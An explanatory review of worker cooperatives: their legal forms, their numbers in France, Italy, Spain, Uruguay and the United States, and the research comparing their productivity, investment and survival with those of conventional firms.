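# Worker cooperatives: performance, access to capital and limits to growth

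## What is a worker cooperative, and how many are there?

A worker cooperative is a firm whose workers own and control it, usually with one vote each. Examples include grocers, builders, cleaning companies, engineering firms and drivers' services. Benveniste (2026), in *Buying Out the Means of Production*, dates the earliest such firms to more than two centuries ago, and France, Italy and Spain have laws meant to promote them. Yet they make up a tiny share of businesses almost everywhere. Economists, who usually call any firm controlled by its workers a "labor-managed firm", have argued for decades about why so few exist. Workers may run firms badly, or they may run them well enough but something stops these firms from starting, finding money or growing.

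### Control and surplus

In a worker cooperative, the workers who hold a vote, called members, have the right to choose who runs the firm and to share its surplus. The surplus is the revenue left after all costs except the members' own pay for work and profit shares. In a conventional firm, both rights belong to investors, who vote in proportion to the capital they own and keep the profit after the firm has paid its wages.

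In *What do we really know about worker co-operatives?*, Pérotin uses a stricter test. Employees must own all or most of the capital, individually or as a group. Every category of employee must be able to join, and most employees must be members. Members have one vote each, regardless of how much they have invested, and they elect the chief executive. A law practice in which every lawyer is a partner fails this test unless the secretaries and cleaners can become partners too. The test does not specify how much say members have over daily work, and in very large cooperatives they take part in decisions mostly through representatives.

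The word "cooperative" also covers firms that belong to their customers or suppliers. Shoppers own consumer cooperatives and farmers own farm cooperatives, while the staff are ordinary employees. French consumer cooperatives had 800,000 members and 3,300 employees in 2024, according to entreprises.coop's *Les entreprises coopératives françaises* (2026), and farm cooperatives had about 316,000 members and 200,000 employees. Scops, the French form of worker cooperative, have more employees (70,972) than members (32,287). The employee figure includes subsidiaries, and some staff are too new to have joined or have chosen not to.

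A firm is not a worker cooperative just because its staff hold shares. In a Spanish *sociedad laboral*, the employees own more than half of the capital but vote in proportion to their holdings. Pérotin reports 11,322 of these firms in 2013 and excludes them from the Spanish total for worker cooperatives. In the United States, an employee stock ownership plan (ESOP) is a trust that holds company shares for employees, often bought with borrowed money, and the employees need not elect anyone who runs the company. The British retailer John Lewis, with more than 93,000 employee "partners", has its own constitution, which divides power between senior managers and everyone else.

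### Where a year's surplus goes

In an Italian example from Benveniste, a cooperative has ten full-time workers, a weekly wage bill of €4,000 and a yearly profit of €50,000. If all ten workers are members, their surplus for the year is €258,000, made up of €208,000 in wages and the €50,000 profit. They receive most of this surplus as ordinary wages, before they decide what to do with the profit.

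Then the members divide the €50,000. Italian law requires at least 30 percent of profit, here €15,000, to go into an indivisible reserve, a fund that the cooperative owns collectively and can never pay out to members. Leaving profit tax aside, the other €35,000 can go to the members as a labor dividend, a share of profit based on work rather than capital. A member who earns €500 a week accounts for one-eighth of the wage bill and so receives one-eighth of the dividend, which is €4,375, or about €84 a week. The law caps labor dividends at 30 percent of a member's earnings, and this dividend is about 17 percent.

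Benveniste studied 527 Italian worker cooperatives, using data from the association Legacoop for 2015 to 2021, and found that only about 47 percent reported paying any labor dividend in a given year.

Members can also leave part of their profit share in the firm. An individual capital account records the capital credited to one member, which the cooperative repays when that member leaves. If the ten Italians put €10,000 of their €35,000 into such accounts, the firm would keep €25,000 of its profit, €15,000 of it permanently and €10,000 until the members left. French cooperatives do something similar on a large scale. Their profit-related pay averaged about €3,700 per employee in 2005, and most of it stayed in blocked accounts with the firm (Fakhfakh, Pérotin and Gago, 2011, *Productivity, Capital and Labor in Labor-Managed and Conventional Firms*).

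Capital earns little in worker cooperatives. In Italy, the yearly return on members' shares cannot exceed the yield on postal savings bonds by more than 2.5 percentage points, so a share is more like a savings deposit than a stake in a business. In France, the national federation CG Scop (2026) reports that its firms gave 46 percent of their 2025 profit to employees and put 42 percent into reserves, leaving 12 percent for everything else, including any return on shares.

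### What a member pays on joining and takes on leaving

A new member of a French cooperative must buy at least one share. Most buy more, and the firm may later require members to spend up to 10 percent of their wages each year on further shares. By 2006 the average member had about €6,300 in the firm, which Fakhfakh and colleagues put at roughly five months' minimum-wage pay. In the United States, the median price of a worker's share is $875, according to the Democracy at Work Institute and U.S. Federation of Worker Cooperatives' *State of the Sector of Worker Cooperatives and Democratic Workplaces 2025* (2025).

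A member who leaves a French cooperative gets back the face value of their shares, with limited scope for extra compensation. This is the main difference from shares in a conventional firm, which sell at a price that reflects the firm's past performance. The departing member has shared in good years through wages and labor dividends but has no claim on the reserves, which in 2006 averaged about €28,300 per employee in France, more than four times the average member's own stake. Even if the cooperative closes, its remaining net assets go to another cooperative or a charity.

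Burdín (2013), in *Are Worker-Managed Firms Really More Likely to Fail?*, describes this kind of ownership as a right to use the firm's assets for as long as one works there. The alternative is to let members hold shares whose value moves with the firm's and sell them to their successors. Fewer than 10 percent of worker-managed firms in Uruguay have such individual shares, and markets in memberships are rare elsewhere too. One difficulty is that a departing member may sell to the highest bidder, and the remaining members then have to work with that person.

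### What the law requires

National rules determine much of this, and they also affect what we can conclude from comparing cooperatives with conventional firms. For example, a tax exemption might keep a weak cooperative in business, or a limit on hired staff might stop a successful one from growing.

| Country | Votes | Reserves | Hired workers | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | One per member; employee-members must hold 65 percent | Part of profit, indivisible | All can join; at least 25 percent of profit goes to all employees, members or not | Income-tax relief for people who invest in a Scop's equity |
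| Italy | Generally one per member; outside funders hold at most one-third | At least 30 percent of profit, indivisible | Non-members' pay at most half of all wages | Up to 70 percent of profit exempt if it goes to reserves or labor dividends |
| Spain (national law) | One per member | At least 20 percent of profit to a compulsory reserve that members cannot divide | Employees' hours generally at most 30 percent of members' hours | Reduced corporate tax |
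| Uruguay | One per member | Most firms own their capital collectively | Permanent employees at most 20 percent of the number of members | No employer payroll tax if the firm keeps to the hiring limit |
| United States | State law and the firm's own rules; normally one per member | No federal requirement | No federal limit | Firm can deduct profit that it pays to members in proportion to work |

The economy ministry's guide, *Qu'est-ce qu'une Scop ?* (economie.gouv.fr, 2022), sets out the French voting rule. A bill before the Sénat in 1977–78 already gave members equal power, whatever share of the capital each held. Employees without a vote still get part of the profit, so members gain little by keeping them out, and French law does not need a tight cap on hiring them. In 2006 only 58 percent of Scop employees were members, but 85 percent of those with at least two years in the firm were.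 The Assemblée nationale examined a bill to raise the tax relief for investors from 18 to 25 percent.

In Italy, labor dividends are exempt from social security contributions, and from 1980 to 2021, the years Benveniste studied, they were taxed at a flat 26 percent. A cooperative there can therefore pay its members lower wages and larger dividends without leaving them worse off, so a comparison of wages alone leaves out part of their pay.

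Burdín used Uruguay's hiring limit to define worker-managed firms because he found that in many firms with the legal form of a producer cooperative, most of the workforce had no control over decisions. He counted a firm as worker-managed only if it started with no more than one non-member employee for every five members.

Spain has a related problem with "false cooperatives", which use the legal form to hide something illegal. An April 2026 reform gave the authorities more grounds to strip a firm of cooperative status, according to *Novedades en relación con la economía social* (2026), by the employers' association CEOE Cantabria. The reform's only change to cooperative taxation was to give housing cooperatives the most favorable treatment. Spain's regions also have power over cooperative law, so the rules in the table vary across the country.

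### How many exist

Italy probably has the most worker cooperatives. Pérotin reports at least 25,000, a 2012 estimate that the Italian researcher Alberto Zevi passed on to her. The estimate is old and doesn't include the number of workers.

Counts of Spain's worker cooperatives differ widely. The national federation counts 20,807 in 2025, in COCETA's *Memoria de gestión 2025* (2026). The labor ministry's tables, MITES's *Cooperativas (COO)*, show 6,846 at the end of 2024, with 96,828 workers. These tables omit thousands of cooperatives whose members all pay social security as self-employed people, but that explains only part of the gap. A wider ministry series, MITES's *Estadística de Entidades de Economía Social inscritas en la Seguridad Social* (2025), shows 18,348 cooperatives of every kind in November 2025, fewer than the federation's total for worker cooperatives alone. Subtracting the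 roughly 4,900 farm, consumer and other cooperatives listed in *Cooperativas (COO)* leaves at most about 13,500 worker cooperatives. The federation may be counting firms that still exist legally but have no one working.

COCETA also prints a figure of 343,634 jobs beside its count of worker cooperatives, but that figure covers Spanish cooperatives of all kinds, including banks, schools and farm cooperatives. The ministry's figure of 96,828 is safer to use for worker cooperatives, though it is certainly too low.

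France keeps better records. At the end of 2025 CG Scop had 4,583 member firms with 94,745 jobs, and 2,732 of those firms were Scops. Most of the others were *sociétés coopératives d'intérêt collectif*, or Scics, in which workers share control with groups such as users or local authorities. Scops and their subsidiaries had about 71,000 jobs in 2024, the latest year with a separate figure. In 2008 there were about 1,900 Scops, which made up less than 0.2 percent of French firms with at least one employee, according to Fakhfakh and colleagues. Britain had perhaps 500 to 600 worker cooperatives in the mid-2010s, by Pérotin's estimate.

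The Democracy at Work Institute and the U.S. Federation of Worker Cooperatives identified 820 firms in the United States in 2024, with an estimated 13,520 workers. They believe the true total is about 1,300 firms and 16,000 workers. If so, the firms they have not found average about five workers each. Both totals include what the two organizations call democratic workplaces, which involve employees in decisions but are not necessarily cooperatives. People tend to omit that qualification when they repeat the numbers. Hadfield (2026) reports in *Building resilience against a polycrisis* that the federation's communications director, speaking at a conference in late 2026, referred simply to more than 1,300 worker co-ops.

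The number of worker cooperatives identified in the United States rose from 254 in 2012 to 820 in 2024, though some of that rise may reflect a more thorough search. The median cooperative has eight workers, and the median age is six years. The mean number of workers is about twice the median because a few cooperatives, particularly drivers' cooperatives, have between 1,000 and 3,000 workers each. These few also account for much of the recent rise in the total number of workers.

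The same organizations also ran a survey, which they describe as "not fully representative" of the field. In the 242 firms that responded, 79 percent of workers were members, and 64 percent of the firms had paid members a share of profit at least once in the previous five years. About 15 percent of respondents were democratic workplaces but not cooperatives. Firms with time to fill in a questionnaire and ties to the organizations that sent it may well be in better shape than the rest, so these percentages are less reliable than the count.

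Benveniste recounts that in 1848 the liberal philosopher and economist John Stuart Mill predicted that worker-controlled firms would come to predominate. Nearly 180 years later, they employ about one in ten thousand American workers, and they remain a small minority of firms even where governments promote them.

Worker cooperatives are rare, but economic theory does not make it obvious that this is because they failed in competition with other firms. The economist Paul Samuelson argued in 1957 that under perfect competition it does not matter whether capital hires labor or labor hires capital. Burdín contrasts this claim with the fact that capital nearly always does the hiring. If cooperatives produce less than other firms with the same workers and equipment, or fail sooner, that is enough to explain why they are rare, but if they perform about as well, their rarity is puzzling.

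## Are worker cooperatives as productive as conventional firms?

Economists who compare worker cooperatives with conventional firms in the same industry mostly find little difference in productivity, once they allow for differences in labor, equipment and staff. This goes against an old prediction that people who share the reward for their work will each do less and rely on the others.

### Sharing the reward

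Suppose an extra hour of careful work adds €40 to a cooperative's surplus, and a worker would want at least €10 to make the effort. If *n* members share the surplus equally, each keeps 1/*n* of the extra output from their own effort. With ten members the worker gets €4, so the hour isn't worth it, and with 100 members the worker gets 40 cents. If all ten members put in the hour, each gets €40, which is €30 more than the minimum they would want. But a member who skips the extra hour while the other nine work it still gets €36.

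When workers share profits, each can free-ride by working less while still taking a share of what the others produce. Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz argued in 1972 that this problem gets worse as more people share the profit, and they expected to find cooperatives mainly where managers would also find effort hard to measure. In their example, which Craig and Pencavel (1995) recount in *Participation and Productivity*, a manager can easily see how well a team of dockworkers loads trucks, but it is harder to direct a lawyer who is preparing a case.

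An employee on a fixed wage keeps none of the €40, which is less than a cooperative member's 1/*n* share, so this arithmetic doesn't show that conventional firms do better. Conventional firms get effort out of people through supervision and the threat of dismissal, so a cooperative needs something that works about as well.

Members of a worker cooperative may monitor each other. If ten members share income equally and one skips an extra hour that would have earned €40, each of the others loses €4, so they have a reason to notice and complain. Eugene Kandel and Edward Lazear analyzed this kind of peer pressure in 1992, but the idea is much older. Blanchard, Burdin and Dean (2025), in *Property Rights, Sick Pay and Effort Supply*, quote Mill's expectation that "the comrades under whose eyes each person works" would disapprove of laziness. They also quote Sidney and Beatrice Webb, who thought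 in 1920 that a foreman could not give orders all day to people with the power to dismiss him.

Craig and Pencavel add that workers know more than outside shareholders about what managers are doing. Workers may also be more willing to suggest a faster method when nobody can use it against them. But Fakhfakh and colleagues point out that members may prefer an easier pace to more money. A cooperative could then produce less than a conventional firm without wasting anything.

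### How to measure the difference

The simplest measure of productivity is value added per worker, which is a firm's sales minus the cost of the materials and services it buys, divided by the number of workers. This measure can mislead because a firm with more machinery per worker will normally produce more per worker, whoever owns it.

A production function allows for this. In its simplest form, it is an equation that researchers fit to data from many firms:

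log *Q* = *a* + *α* log *L* + *β* log *K* + *λC*

Here *Q* is output, *L* is labor and *K* is capital. If *α* is 0.6, then 1 percent more labor goes with about 0.6 percent more output. *C* is a dummy variable that equals 1 for a cooperative and 0 for any other firm. Its coefficient, *λ*, measures the difference in total factor productivity, which is output relative to what a firm's labor and capital would be expected to produce. If *λ* is 0.05, cooperatives get about 5 percent more output from the same labor and capital.

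When researchers use a dummy variable to compare cooperatives with conventional firms, they assume that the percentage difference in output is the same whatever the mix of labor and capital. But if members take better care of machines, for example, an extra machine may add more output in a cooperative than in a conventional firm. Researchers can therefore estimate a separate production function for each type of firm. They then calculate what the cooperatives would produce with their own labor and capital if they followed the conventional firms' function, and what the conventional firms would produce with theirs if they followed the cooperatives' function.

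### The French comparison

Fakhfakh and colleagues used all three methods on about 7,000 French firms a year, including about 500 cooperatives. Nearly all the firms had at least 20 employees. The first panel covers seven industries from 1987 to 1990, and the second covers four manufacturing industries from 1989 to 1996. Their production function is more flexible than the one above because it lets the effect of extra labor or capital vary with how much the firm already has. They also adjusted for the shares of managers, supervisors and women in the workforce. They adjusted for market share as well, because a firm that can charge high prices will otherwise look more productive than it is.

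| Industry | Value added per worker, cooperatives (€1,000) | Value added per worker, conventional firms (€1,000) | Cooperatives' total factor productivity compared with conventional firms' |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1987–1990** | | | |
| Capital goods | 31.4 | 36.4 | −6% |
| White goods | 30.3 | 34.2 | −8% |
| Consumer goods | 30.8 | 31.3 | +8% |
| Construction | 29.3 | 30.2 | −1% |
| Transport | 35.9 | 32.6 | −10% |
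| Business services | 37.1 | 40.3 | −8% |
| Consumer services | 21.6 | 26.4 | −4% |
| **1989–1996** | | | |
| Capital goods | 33.1 | 39.8 | −7% |
| Printing and publishing | 39.7 | 42.9 | +9% |
| Paper and wood | 33.0 | 42.1 | +43% |
| Metals | 34.6 | 37.3 | 0% |

Conventional firms had higher value added per worker in ten of these eleven comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. In the last column, which includes all the adjustments, only the figure for paper and wood is significant, and it favors cooperatives.

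A productivity gap that isn't statistically significant may still be real. In construction, with 645 yearly observations of cooperatives, the data rule out a difference of more than about 5 percent either way, which is good evidence that the two kinds of firm are about equally productive. The business services estimate rests on only 71 observations and provides almost no evidence either way, since it is compatible with cooperatives producing less than half as much as conventional firms or twice as much.

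In the second panel, the results depend heavily on the adjustments. Without them, cooperatives in capital goods and in printing produced roughly a third less than conventional firms with the same labor and capital. But the conventional firms were much larger, and in capital goods managers made up 32 percent of their staff, against 8 percent in cooperatives. Adjusting for the share of managers is right if conventional firms do more of the kind of work that needs them. If good managers avoid cooperatives because pay differences are narrower there, the adjustment removes a real disadvantage of worker ownership from the comparison.

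The paper and wood figure comes from only 13 cooperatives, and the gap appears only after adjusting for market share. Fakhfakh and colleagues also tried a method that allows for the possibility that higher productivity leads firms to hire and invest more. With this method, the cooperatives' estimated advantage fell to about 18 percent in paper and wood. They also had an advantage of about 7 percent in printing, with no significant difference in the other two industries. To use this method, the researchers had to add cooperatives with fewer than 20 employees, but they did not add equally small conventional firms.

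The third method gave the most favorable results for cooperatives. In four of the seven industries in the first panel, conventional firms would have produced more with the cooperatives' production function than with their own. But the estimated gains are too large to be believable: conventional construction firms would have produced over seven times as much, and conventional transport firms over 150 times as much. The transport function was estimated from 22 cooperatives, too few to show what would happen in other firms. In the second panel, conventional firms in paper and metals would have produced more with their own function under both statistical methods. Fakhfakh and colleagues conclude in the published 2012 version that firms overall would produce more by organizing work as cooperatives do, but this conclusion is much less secure than their finding that productivity is about equal.

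### Capital, scale and growth in France

The same data are relevant to whether cooperatives invest too little. According to one theory, members are reluctant to pay for investments whose returns arrive after they leave (the horizon problem), so cooperatives should have little capital, grow slowly and stay inefficiently small.

Fakhfakh and colleagues found no significant difference in fixed assets per worker between cooperatives and conventional firms in seven of the eleven comparisons. Conventional firms had more in the other four, including consumer services, where they had almost twice as much (€18,700 against €9,800). In the first panel, conventional firms employed more people on average in three industries, cooperatives employed more in two, and there was no clear difference in the other two.

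Cooperatives' fixed assets grew at least as fast as those of conventional firms in every industry. In business services, they grew by 18.6 percent a year, compared with 9.7 percent for conventional firms. France's rules on indivisible reserves may partly explain this growth.

Between 1987 and 1990, employment grew more slowly in cooperatives than in conventional firms in white goods, consumer goods and transport, and faster only in construction. In transport, it grew by 1.1 percent a year in cooperatives and 3.7 percent in conventional firms. In the second panel, which includes a recession, cooperatives did better in two industries. In metals, for example, they added 0.9 percent a year to their workforce while conventional firms cut theirs by 1 percent. According to the summary of the published version, cooperatives "grow as fast or faster in all industries", but in the working paper's figures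 this is true of capital and not of jobs.

An inefficiently small firm should have increasing returns to scale, meaning that 10 percent more labor and capital would raise its output by more than 10 percent. In the first panel, both types of firm mostly had decreasing returns. In the second, cooperatives had higher returns than conventional firms in all four industries, as the theory predicts. But the two types had different production functions, so Fakhfakh and colleagues repeated the comparison using the same function for both. With the cooperatives' function, cooperatives still had higher returns in three of the four industries, but with the conventional firms' function, cooperatives had lower returns in all four. These results give little reason to think that French cooperatives were too small to be efficient.

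### Plywood mills

Craig and Pencavel compared plywood mills in Washington state, where cooperatives and conventional firms made the same product with nearly identical machines. This was a cleaner comparison than one within an industry such as "capital goods", which contains very different businesses. They collected 170 observations of 34 mills between 1968 and 1986. Seven mills were cooperatives, 19 were unionized conventional mills and eight were non-union conventional mills.

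The most visible difference inside the mills was the number of supervisors. A survey by Edward Greenberg, cited by Craig and Pencavel, found six or seven per shift in conventional mills and one or two in cooperatives. One cooperative quadrupled its supervisors when it became a conventional firm. "Before I had 250 bosses," said the manager of a converted mill, who was happy with the change.

Craig and Pencavel estimated that plywood cooperatives were 13 to 15 percent more productive than conventional non-union mills, though with so few mills the difference was not statistically significant. Plywood is a hard test for cooperatives because a supervisor can easily see how much work someone is doing, which by Alchian and Demsetz's reasoning should give conventional firms the advantage.

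Cooperatives got 36 percent more output from each log than non-union mills, measured in logarithms. They did not get more from each hour of work, and among mills that made only plywood their output per hour was 16 percent lower, although this difference was not significant either. Members may have spent extra time cutting the sheets carefully to waste less wood. But unionized mills also got 19 percent more output from each log than non-union mills, so ownership can't be the whole explanation.

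This also helps to explain why Katrina and Matthew Berman reached a conflicting result in 1989, when they estimated that cooperative mills produced about 19 percent less than conventional ones. Craig and Pencavel note that the Bermans' production function left out logs, the input that the cooperatives saved.

Craig and Pencavel also compared the output that different mills' production functions predict from the same inputs, a method Fakhfakh and colleagues later used. With the cooperatives' actual labor, logs and machines, the cooperative function predicts 6 to 11 percent more output than the non-union one. With the non-union mills' inputs, it predicts over 50 percent more. The larger figure is less reliable because the non-union mills were at most half the size of the others and mostly made only veneer, the thin sheets that go into plywood, while none of the cooperatives specialized in veneer.

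Having few supervisors may have had a drawback, as cooperative mills reported far more accidents than conventional ones. In a 1991 study that Craig and Pencavel also cite, Grunberg suggested that this was partly because workers could claim for injuries more easily with fewer supervisors, but also concluded that the cooperatives gave safety a very low priority.

### Work that is hard to supervise

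Alchian and Demsetz argued that work like a lawyer's is hard for a manager to direct and monitor. If they were right, cooperatives should do best in work that depends on knowledge and judgment. *A Real Utopia Under What Conditions?* (Young-Hyman, Magne and Kruse, 2022) studied French worker cooperatives with this kind of work in mind. *From Tradeoff to Advantage* (Young-Hyman, 2026) reports that worker control can both raise productivity and reduce inequality in knowledge-intensive industries. If so, the small average differences in productivity in other French data may hide an advantage for cooperatives in some kinds of work.

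All of these studies infer effort from output. Blanchard and colleagues measured it more directly, by whether people turned up for work. Uruguay's public insurance pays people who are off sick 70 percent of their wage up to a cap, which the government raised in steps from January 2011. This increased sick pay for better-paid workers but not for those whose benefit had always been below the cap. Blanchard and colleagues compared how absence changed in these two groups between 2008 and 2013, among about 3,500 people in worker cooperatives and 53,000 in conventional firms.

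Among workers who gained from the reform, the chance of being off sick in a given month rose by 1.6 percentage points more in cooperatives than in conventional firms, a difference equal to 40 percent of the cooperative workers' earlier rate. The increase occurred among members rather than hired employees, and only in cooperatives with 20 or more workers.

The 1/*n* arithmetic predicts the difference between small and large cooperatives, but it can't explain why members took more leave than the employees of conventional firms, who keep no share of the extra output. Job security is a more likely reason. After the reform, the monthly chance of dismissal among affected workers rose by 0.8 percentage points more in conventional firms than in cooperatives, compared with an earlier rate of only about 1 percent. Part of that gap arose because dismissals fell at cooperatives.

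A survey of about 400 Uruguayan firms fits this explanation. Small cooperatives had fewer supervisors for their size than small conventional firms and relied more on warnings from coworkers. Large cooperatives had about as many supervisors as large conventional firms, but their managers considered supervisors less important for discipline and ranked absenteeism as their biggest staffing problem.

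However, more sick leave doesn't necessarily mean less effort. Most of the increase came from absences of more than six weeks, which are more likely to involve serious illness, and some employees of conventional firms may have gone to work ill for fear of losing their jobs. Other evidence does suggest some shirking, since leave for complaints that doctors find hard to verify, such as back pain, increased more in cooperatives. Blanchard and colleagues did not measure output. Their results suggest that mutual monitoring works in small cooperatives and weakens in larger ones, but not that large cooperatives are less productive overall.

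### Ownership without control

The French, plywood and Uruguayan results all come from firms that their workers control. Research on employee stock ownership plans (ESOPs) concerns a weaker form of worker ownership, because ESOPs need not give employees any control.

The largest recent study of this kind, a March 2026 paper by Fidan Ana Kurtulus and six co-authors, linked US Census data on factories to pension records. *Research on Federal Datasets Finds Employee Ownership Companies More Productive*, from the employee-ownership organization NCEO, summarizes the results. About 600 workplaces adopted an employee stock ownership plan (ESOP) between 2010 and 2015, which raised their labor productivity by an average of 5.6 to 6.7 percent by 2015, after adjustments for capital, materials, management practices and industry trends. Workplaces that adopted an ESOP and also kept group performance pay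 gained about 13 percent.

These figures do not measure the effect of also giving employees the votes. They may also be higher than the effect an ESOP would have elsewhere, because companies that expect to benefit from a plan, or that are already improving, are probably more likely to adopt one.

Some research has tried to separate the effect of workers' financial stake in a firm from the effect of their control over it. *The productivity effects of worker participation* (Estrin, Jones and Svejnar, 1987) found that, in Western worker cooperatives, profit sharing had the most consistently positive effect on productivity. The effects of individual share ownership and participation in decisions were slightly less consistent, while collectively owned capital had either no significant effect or a negative one. *Worker Participation and Productivity* (Doucouliagos, 1995) pooled the results of earlier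 studies and found that profit sharing and employee share ownership had larger effects in worker cooperatives than in conventional firms. One interpretation is that a share of the profit motivates people more when they also have a say in how the firm makes it.

### Who forms and joins a cooperative

Nobody has converted randomly chosen firms into cooperatives to measure the effect on their output. If workers set up cooperatives mainly where worker control works well, comparisons between existing cooperatives and conventional firms show how worker control performs in those places, not how it would perform in an average firm.

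Craig and Pencavel doubted that any special advantage at the start mattered much for plywood cooperatives. Most of the cooperatives dated from the decade after the Second World War, when founders were copying Olympia Veneer, a very profitable mill. Private owners who sold mills to workers usually did so because profits were low or negative, and some cooperatives started with worn-out plants. None of the cooperatives in the sample formed during the study period, so any early advantage had probably faded. But the sample covered only 37.5 percent of the possible observations from active cooperatives, partly because it relied on cooperatives that let the researchers see their annual reports.

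Firms that stop being cooperatives can also bias the comparison. If struggling cooperatives convert into conventional firms, those that remain will make the cooperative form look more productive than it is. If the most profitable ones sell out to investors, as Olympia Veneer did in 1954, the form will look less productive than it is. French law makes both kinds of exit very difficult. Fakhfakh and colleagues add that their data include more new and dying firms among the cooperatives than among the conventional firms, which should lower the cooperatives' measured productivity.

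Selection among workers is harder to account for. Shared profits may attract unusually hard workers, secure jobs may attract people who want an easier life, and narrow pay differences may drive away the most able. Adjusting for the number of managers and supervisors does not account for how good they are. Blanchard and colleagues followed 1,746 people who moved between the two types of firm and found that they were 1.3 percentage points more likely to be off sick in a given month while working in a cooperative. This makes it less likely that absence is higher in cooperatives simply because they attract absence-prone people. Benveniste follows firms through worker buyouts, which removes many of the lasting differences between firms from the comparison.

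The most serious selection problem in the French study is probably the choice of industries. Fakhfakh and colleagues needed cooperatives to compare, so they left out industries with none, such as pharmaceuticals, aeronautics and energy, and those where cooperatives made up less than 2 percent of the firms in their data. But if cooperatives are missing from those industries because they can't compete there, the finding of equal productivity elsewhere gives an incomplete picture of why they are rare. The main samples also exclude firms with fewer than 20 employees, so they omit cooperatives that closed before growing that large.

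## Are they rare because they fail, or because few are founded?

Worker cooperatives seem to last at least as long as conventional firms, so failure is unlikely to be the main reason they are rare. A more likely reason is that very few people who start firms start a cooperative.

The number of firms of any kind depends on how many open, close, and convert to or from that kind each year. Without conversions, if *B* firms open and a share *h* of existing firms closes each year, the total settles at *B*/*h*, where closures equal openings. With 100 openings a year and an annual closure rate of 10 percent, the total would be 1,000 firms.

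Failure can explain only part of why worker cooperatives are rare. Cooperatives made up less than 0.2 percent of French firms in 2008. If one new French firm in ten were a cooperative, cooperatives would have to close more than 50 times as fast as other firms for their share to be that small. If other firms lasted ten years on average, the average cooperative would last about ten weeks.

The usual explanations for rarity predict different patterns. If cooperatives are badly run or short of investment, they should close sooner than other firms. If they degenerate, they should become conventional firms but stay in business. If they are hard or unrewarding to start, few should open, but those that do should last as long as other firms. These patterns can overlap, because people who expect a cooperative to do badly may never start one, and a weakness in the firm would then appear as a low founding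 rate.

### The risk of closure in Uruguay

The hazard of closure is the chance that a firm closes in a given period if it was still open when the period began. If 100 firms open and 20 close in each of the first two years, the hazard rises from 20 to 25 percent, because only 80 firms were still open at the start of the second year.

Burdín compared this hazard for worker-managed and conventional firms in Uruguay, using monthly social security records from January 1997 to July 2009. The records cover every firm in 112 industries that had at least one registered producer cooperative. Even in these industries, only 223 of the 29,125 firms that opened during the period (0.8%) were worker-managed by his definition.

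By the end of the period, 40.4 percent of the worker-managed firms had closed, compared with 53 percent of the conventional ones. The comparison somewhat favors cooperatives because Uruguayan law requires them to have at least six members, while 84 percent of conventional firms started with fewer than six workers, and very small firms tend to close sooner. Cooperatives also pay no employer payroll tax on their members' wages.

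To adjust for such differences, Burdín used a Cox model, a standard equation for studying how long things last:

*h*(*t*) = *h*₀(*t*) × exp(*β*₁*C* + *β*₂*X*)

Here *h*(*t*) is the hazard at age *t*, *C* is 1 for a worker-managed firm and 0 for any other, and *X* stands for the firm's starting size, starting wage, industry and year of opening. The term *h*₀(*t*) lets the hazard vary with age in any pattern. The model assumes that worker management multiplies the hazard by the same factor, exp(*β*₁), at every age.

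| Firms compared | Worker-managed firms' hazard compared with conventional firms' |
|---|---|
| All new firms | 25% lower |
| Firms that started with at least six workers | 40% lower |
| The same, adjusted for payroll tax | 29% lower |
| Services, all sizes | 46% lower |
| Manufacturing, all sizes | 19% higher (not significant) |
| Transport, all sizes | 1% higher (not significant) |

The 29 percent is a difference in the rate at which firms close, not in the number that survive. When half of a group of conventional firms had closed, about 61 percent of similar worker-managed firms would still be open. The estimate is imprecise, because the data are consistent with a hazard anywhere from 1 to 49 percent lower.

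The advantage came from services. Burdín attributes this to service firms needing less equipment, so workers' difficulty in raising capital matters less there. Tax may also be part of the explanation. During these years the government cut payroll tax for conventional manufacturers, first to half the general rate and then, from mid-2001 to mid-2007, to zero. Much of road transport got similar relief. Cooperatives showed no advantage in the sectors where their competitors also had tax breaks. When Burdín adjusted for payroll tax across all industries together, an advantage remained, but he did not adjust for it in his separate estimates for each sector.

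Because members decide whether to close the firm, they may also keep a weak business going to save their jobs, where an investor would shut it. If this were the main reason for the lower hazard of closure, the gap should be widest when other jobs are scarce. Burdín found a hazard about 35 percent lower during the deep recession of 1999–2002, and about 40 percent lower during the boom of 2004–2007. This is evidence against the idea that members keep firms open only because they lack other work, though they may value their jobs in good times too. They may also have little to gain from closing the firm where the law stops them from sharing out the reserves.

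About a third of worker-managed firms' survival advantage disappeared when Burdín adjusted for how much each firm's workforce fluctuated. Steady employment may help firms last, for instance by making it worthwhile to train people. Causation could also run the other way, since firms in trouble lay people off, but the advantage also shrank when he used only fluctuations before 2004 to predict closures from 2004 on.

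Among firms that stayed open and had started with at least six workers, employment grew by about 4.7 percent a year in conventional firms and 2.1 percent in worker-managed ones. Burdín also cites a 2009 survey in which Uruguayan worker-managed firms had lower value added per worker and invested less. His results are good evidence that worker-managed firms do not close unusually fast, but much weaker evidence that they perform better.

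### Survival in other countries

*The Relative Survival of Worker Cooperatives and Barriers to Their Creation* (Olsen, 2013) compares survival studies from five countries with American data on new businesses in general. The table shows how many years passed before a quarter, and then half, of each group had closed.

| Group | A quarter closed: cooperatives | A quarter closed: conventional firms | Half closed: cooperatives | Half closed: conventional firms |
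|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, opened 1975–81 | 3 | 1 | 5 or more | 4 |
| UK, opened 1982–83 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| France, opened 1987 | 3 or 4 | – | – | – |
| Uruguay, 1997–2009 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| Israel, 1924–92 | 2 | – | 4 | – |
| Canada, 1940–87 | 5 | – | 18 | – |
| United States, 1977–2010 | – | 1 | – | 4 |

Only the British cooperatives that opened in 1982–83 did worse than conventional firms in the same country. Olsen gives the period for France as three years in one place and four in another, but adds that fewer than 60 percent of conventional French firms lasted that long. The Canadian figures are remarkably high, but they come from registers, directories and newspapers, which may have missed cooperatives that closed quickly. Three-quarters of the Israeli cooperatives were gone after ten years. But non-members made up more than half of the cooperatives' workforce after 1980, so some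 of the apparent failures may have been successful cooperatives that became conventional firms.

Cooperatives also tend to close at a different age from conventional firms. Pérotin (2004), in *Early Cooperative Survival*, followed 2,740 French worker cooperatives created between 1977 and 1993, of which 1,660 disappeared during the period. In conventional French firms, the risk of closure was highest at the start and then declined, which researchers call the "liability of newness". The cooperatives had a "liability of adolescence", with few closures in the first year and the highest risk in the third and fourth. Enthusiasm and pooled savings may keep a group going through early trouble that would make a single owner give up. If so, comparisons over one or two years make cooperatives look more durable than they are.

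The small number of surviving American worker cooperatives is weak evidence that they fail unusually often. Olsen estimates that people have created about 2,000 in the United States since the 1790s, and a 2009 census found 223. That is a failure rate of almost 90 percent over two centuries, but about three-quarters of all new American business establishments close within 18 years.

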